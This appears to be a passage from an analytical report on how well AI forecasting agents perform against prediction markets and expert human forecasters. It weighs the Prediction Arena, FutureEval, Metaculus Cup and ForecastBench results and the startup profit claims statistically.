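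**Fees and spreads.** If the cheapest share on offer costs 62 cents and the exchange charges a 1-cent fee, the 3-cent advantage is gone. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past trading on Kalshi and found that agents that simply trade a lot can do badly because of such costs and losing positions.

In a thin market, where few people trade, the price can be wrong, but a trader can buy only a few shares before it moves. A high percentage return on a small account may therefore be impossible to repeat with more money.

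The most detailed public test with real money is *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. The models could search the web and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, but could put no more than 15% of their account into one market. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%.

The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they traded for the last four weeks of the test. They could choose from all of Polymarket's markets but only from a fixed list on Kalshi, so the two results don't measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues also valued open positions at the price a buyer was currently offering, which counts part of the trading cost as an immediate loss. We therefore can't tell from the losses how much came from bad forecasts and how much from costs or badly chosen stakes.

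One of the models won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket positions, but the percentage of winning trades is as incomplete a measure as the hit rate. A trader who pays 80 cents per share and wins 71.4% of the time loses an average of 8.6 cents per share. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that winning often with shares bought at 20 cents suggests real insight, but winning with shares bought at 99 cents is little evidence of it.

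### The profit claims of 2026

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that the founder of Preseen, a forecasting startup, had told the blog's author, Scott Alexander, that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. It also reported FutureSearch's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%. Both companies stand to benefit from such claims. South Park Commons, which lists Preseen among its companies, mentions Preseen's pilots with some of the world's largest hedge funds.

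If the figures are right, Preseen's profit is unlikely to be luck alone. The account grew about 57,000-fold, and as with the imaginary bankroll in a sequential test, the chance of such growth at fair prices is at most 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. If 1,000 similar bots had tried, the chance of even one growing that much by luck would be below 2%, but if a million people had tried, up to about 17 could be expected to do so.

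The number of attempts therefore matters, and losing traders rarely publicize their results. The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026) reports that more than 70% of Kalshi traders lost money over six months. The calculation also assumes that nobody added money to the account during the period. Alexander believes the founder, but his post gives only the two amounts and the period, not the trades or account statements readers would need to check the claim.

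Even a genuine profit of this size wouldn't show that the AI is generally more accurate than the market. Alexander suggests that speed and diligence explain part of the profit, because a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. A person may need hours to find one wrong price, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. The founder told him that the AI couldn't do it again, because it had already made the easy profits on Kalshi and similar bots had begun to compete for the rest.

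FutureSearch discloses more about its claim. It says it made forecasts for every company in the S&P 500 stock index on 5 August 2025, then built a portfolio that bet on the most undervalued stocks and against the most overvalued ones. By May 2026, the portfolio's annualized alpha, the return that general market movements don't explain, was 21%. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by how much returns vary, was 3.1.

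If that ratio is an annual figure, as is usual, nine months of such returns are about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That would be fairly strong evidence if this was the only portfolio FutureSearch tried. But all the positions came from forecasts made on one day, so a single trend that favoured many of the chosen stocks could explain much of the gain. It was also a paper portfolio, so FutureSearch did not buy or sell any shares.

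## Agents against expert human forecasters, 2024 to 2026

In 2026, two public programmes reported that the best forecasting agents had almost caught up with expert human forecasters. In Metaculus's FutureEval, bots and Pros answer the same questions in the same weeks. ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024 on different questions, so its result depends on how well it adjusts for question difficulty.

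### How FutureEval matches bots with Pros

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Spring 2026 tournament released one bot question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. Each week, Metaculus also picked some of the upcoming questions at random and gave them to ten Pros. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period. Neither group could see the other's forecasts, but the Pros could read and discuss one another's.

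The Pros and the bots both forecast 99 scored questions, of which 63 were yes/no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. Metaculus ranked all the bots on the questions the Pros didn't answer and put the top ten on the bot team. It then combined each team's forecasts into one forecast per question, using the median for yes/no questions and the average distribution for numeric ones, and compared the two teams by their head-to-head score.

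Metaculus chose the bot team using questions outside the shared set, and this affected which bots made the team. If it had used all 297 scored questions, the bots cassi and jonahSingerbot would have replaced laertes and nostreambot. On the shared questions, cassi had the fourth-highest total of any bot and jonahSingerbot the sixth-highest, so they would have joined the team partly because of luck on the questions used to test it.

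The two sets of questions aren't fully independent. Metaculus splits the questions at random within each week, so a single large event can affect both sets, and a bot that happened to favor the right outcome would do well in both. The format also spares bots some penalties. If a bot doesn't answer a question, the team's forecast comes from the other members, and the site rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range.

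Metaculus lists its Pros among its services, so it benefits if they look good. It also runs the bot tournaments, which attract more interest if the bots do well. It has used the same rule to choose the bot team since early 2025, which gives it less opportunity to influence the result.

### Six comparisons

The table gives the bot team's average score per question. A negative score means that the Pros were more accurate.

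| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by p = 0.935) |

On yes/no questions, the bots would score −20 if they gave 57% to every outcome that the Pros gave 70%. They would score −1.25 if they gave those outcomes 69%.

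The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons. Those seasons show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout, a value inside all four intervals.

The bots' score rose by 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, about four standard errors, which is much too large a rise to be luck. Easier questions could explain part of it, because two teams that both give 95% to the actual outcome can't differ much in score. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points to 18, so the two teams' forecasts had become more alike. If easier questions were the whole explanation, the gap between the teams should have shrunk by a similar proportion, a little more than half, but it shrank by 94%.

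Better models probably contributed to the bots' improvement. Metaculus ran eight pairs of its own bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting. The software around the models seems to have improved too, since Metaculus's best simple bot, which runs one fixed prompt, fell from second of 96 bots in Q2 2025 to 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

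Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant change from Spring to Summer (p = 0.784). The measured gap was smaller in Summer, but the estimate was less precise. A two-sided p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in Spring. The published Spring p-value of 0.247 came from a one-sided test. The two-sided value, which is comparable with Summer's, would be about 0.49.

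The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions in the Spring match, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so counting wins would give a different impression of the match. This can happen when one team is more confident than the other. Suppose the Pros give 97% to No on 100 questions and the bots give 94%. If five of the 100 events happen, the Pros win 95 questions by 3 points each and lose five by 69 points each, so the bots finish slightly ahead.

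### How many questions would settle it

The Spring match had 99 questions and a standard deviation of about 18 points. Under the usual sample-size formula, a match of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points, so it would almost certainly have revealed the 20-point gap of Q2 2025. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take far more:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 18.15}{1.25}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}650$$

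At 99 questions a season, collecting that many would take 17 seasons, or more than five years at three seasons a year. Both the bots and the Pros would have changed long before then. The number of questions needed also depends on how much the teams disagree. If the Summer match also had about 100 questions, its standard deviation was about 32 points. With that much variation, the same gap would require more than 5,000 questions.

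The matches are too small to show which team is better, but they limit how far apart the teams can be. Combining the two 2026 seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. At −4.1, the bots would be giving about 67% to outcomes that the Pros put at 70%.

The Spring result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, because its 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8. The Summer result would narrowly fail because its interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, even though its measured gap is smaller. Metaculus doesn't claim equality for either season.

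The results for separate question types are weaker evidence still. In Spring, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. In Q2 2025, it had done worse on numeric questions (−23.2) than on yes/no questions (−14.8). Bots also have a mechanical advantage on numeric questions because they can submit a distribution with a spike at every whole number, while people have to draw theirs on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of some questions when it noticed this.

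### Teams and individuals

Metaculus also ranked individual Pros and bots on the shared questions, and the Pros did better in that ranking. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In Summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

These rankings use total peer scores, which favour entrants that answered every question. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered 71 of the 99 Spring questions, ranked 15th by total score. Its average of 23.2 points per question (interval 11 to 35) would have put it fifth, behind four Pros. GreeneiBot2, the bot with the highest total, averaged 20.5, while the ten Pros averaged 22.6.

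Luck also affects individual places more than the team result. Summer had 274 bots and only ten Pros, so the bots had many more chances of a lucky result. This makes the nine Pros' lead in Spring more impressive, but it also means that the drop from nine to four overstates the change if a few bots had a lucky season.

Combining forecasts helps explain why the teams were closer than the individuals. In Spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, about 3 points worse than the team of ten bots. Combining forecasts may help the Pros less, because they had already seen each other's forecasts. But adding weak bots doesn't help. In Summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

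Someone who takes the median forecast of several of the best bots can therefore expect accuracy close to a Pro team's on questions like these. The evidence for relying on any one bot is weaker. None of the top ten bots in the Spring tournament was clearly better than the others, so someone choosing a single bot couldn't be sure of picking the best.

The difference between teams and individuals also matters for predictions of when AI will catch up. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten extended the trend in FutureEval's scores for plain models and added nine months of progress to account for good software. It estimated that the best agents scored about 31 points, against the Pros' 36, and would reach parity in about six months. The Spring match, which used questions from January to April, had already been nearly even, but the bots competed as a team of ten.

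### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. In the Spring 2026 Cup, humans came first and second, and a bot from the forecasting startup Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win the Summer Cup.

By 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes led that Cup with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (De Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen, but compares such placings to exhibition results and doesn't treat them as proof that agents equal human forecasters. A 40-point lead is small, because a single surprising question can change a total by more than that.

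Rankings in the Cup are unstable. Only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten in July, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to about 40th. With only about fifty questions, luck can easily cause such changes.

Repeated success is better evidence of skill than one high placing because it is harder to explain by luck. The bots laertes and manticAI did well in both Cups and were in FutureEval's Spring bot team. A bot called cassi was fourth in the Cup on 20 August, after finishing sixth in the Spring bot tournament. Its name suggests that it comes from Cassi AI, the company with the top AI system on ForecastBench. However, some of these contests overlapped in time, and a bot's maker may have changed it between them.

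The Metaculus Cup for autumn 2026 runs until 1 January 2027.

### ForecastBench's parity statement

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It based this on tests of whether each system's overall score differed significantly from the superforecasters':

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
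| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side, and the institute didn't set a margin within which it would count the two as equal. The evidence for parity is weaker for the other companies' entries, whose scores differ from the superforecasters' by about one standard error.

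AI systems do better on dataset questions, which ForecastBench generates from published data series. The institute reports that they matched superforecasters on these questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, up from one shortly before. The institute suggests that AI systems have an advantage here because they can look up large amounts of data and calculate base rates.

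The 17 entries are not independent confirmations, because the top three all came from one company, Torchcast, and entries that answer the same questions are affected by much of the same luck. The preliminary leaderboard can also change quickly. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

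Cassi's system and one anonymous entry were the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events that call for judgment. But the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions, so a narrow lead is weak evidence of who is better.

Besides the age of the superforecasters' predictions, the institute lists two caveats: the results may shift as more questions resolve, and many of the systems' intervals overlap substantially. It concludes that the data are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. The institute runs the benchmark, so it benefits from the attention that a milestone like parity attracts.

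### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which would lose business if cheap agents matched its superforecasters, replied in "Not So Fast". It mainly objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in July 2024. AI companies can submit a new version whenever they like, which gives them more chances to improve and to get lucky. Good Judgment had already complained in April that the two sides answered different questions.

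Good Judgment argues that the 2024 exercise didn't show superforecasters at their best. They worked largely alone, had little time and rarely updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, whereas a basic commercial project has at least 16, who discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment cites a randomized trial from Philip Tetlock's research project in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

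Given that objection, "superforecasters" in the parity claim means good forecasters who answered a quick survey. A team with time to talk might have done better. But a reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues pointed out that the comparison also favours the humans in one way. ForecastBench compares single models with the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. This applies less to systems such as Cassi's, which combine several models.

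Another objection, raised by Good Judgment, is that AI developers now know exactly which data series the dataset questions use and can tune their systems to them, while the superforecasters saw these questions for the first time. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Developers can practise on these types of question, though they can't learn the answers in advance. A high score on dataset questions is therefore good evidence of skill at forecasting those series, but weaker evidence of skill on unfamiliar problems.

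Good Judgment's evidence that humans still lead is weaker than its criticism of the benchmark. It says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but concedes that this is a small sample. It also cites the Pros' large leads in Metaculus's tournaments, which was accurate for the seasons up to mid-2025. The near-tie from Spring 2026 wasn't public until September, when Wilson published *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

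### Why the two programmes can disagree

The programmes could reach different conclusions without either being wrong, because they test different things.

| | FutureEval | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Yes/no, numeric and multiple-choice, mostly decided within months | Yes/no only, half from data series and half from forecasting sites |
| Human side | Ten Pros, who can discuss each question | Median of superforecasters working largely alone in July 2024 |
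| AI side | Combined forecast of ten bots | Single entries, some of which combine several models |
| Same questions for both sides | Yes | No |
| Human or market forecasts shown to the AI | Pros' forecasts hidden | Market price supplied on market questions |

An agent that is good at finding and extrapolating data would gain more on ForecastBench, where data-series questions make up half the overall score. FutureEval's Pros probably set a higher standard than the 2024 survey, since they had three days per question and could learn from each other. But a team of ten bots is also stronger than a single bot, so a company that submits one agent could reach parity on ForecastBench and still trail the Pros.

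Access to prices matters most on ForecastBench's market questions. Dominus found that neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters demonstrably beat the market price, so parity between them doesn't show how much either adds to that price. On FutureEval, the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, but either group may find a price for a similar question on an outside market.

FutureEval is the more direct evidence for someone choosing a forecaster today, because its bots and Pros answered the same questions at the same time. It supports using a group of strong bots for short-term questions where any advantage the Pros still have wouldn't justify their cost. ForecastBench covers more questions and longer horizons. It shows most clearly that many agents now do at least as well on questions about data series as superforecasters did in 2024. Neither programme has tested agents against a full superforecaster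 team that updates its forecasts over months.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-time survey to "merely reset the clock". It proposes a continuous competition instead, in which forecasters update their forecasts and real decision-makers supply questions.

A single round could also miss a small gap between agents and superforecasters. If superforecasters answered all 500 questions and the paired differences in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.15, the round would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.019. The superforecasters' lead in early 2026 was 0.017, and the latest results suggest that any remaining gap is smaller.
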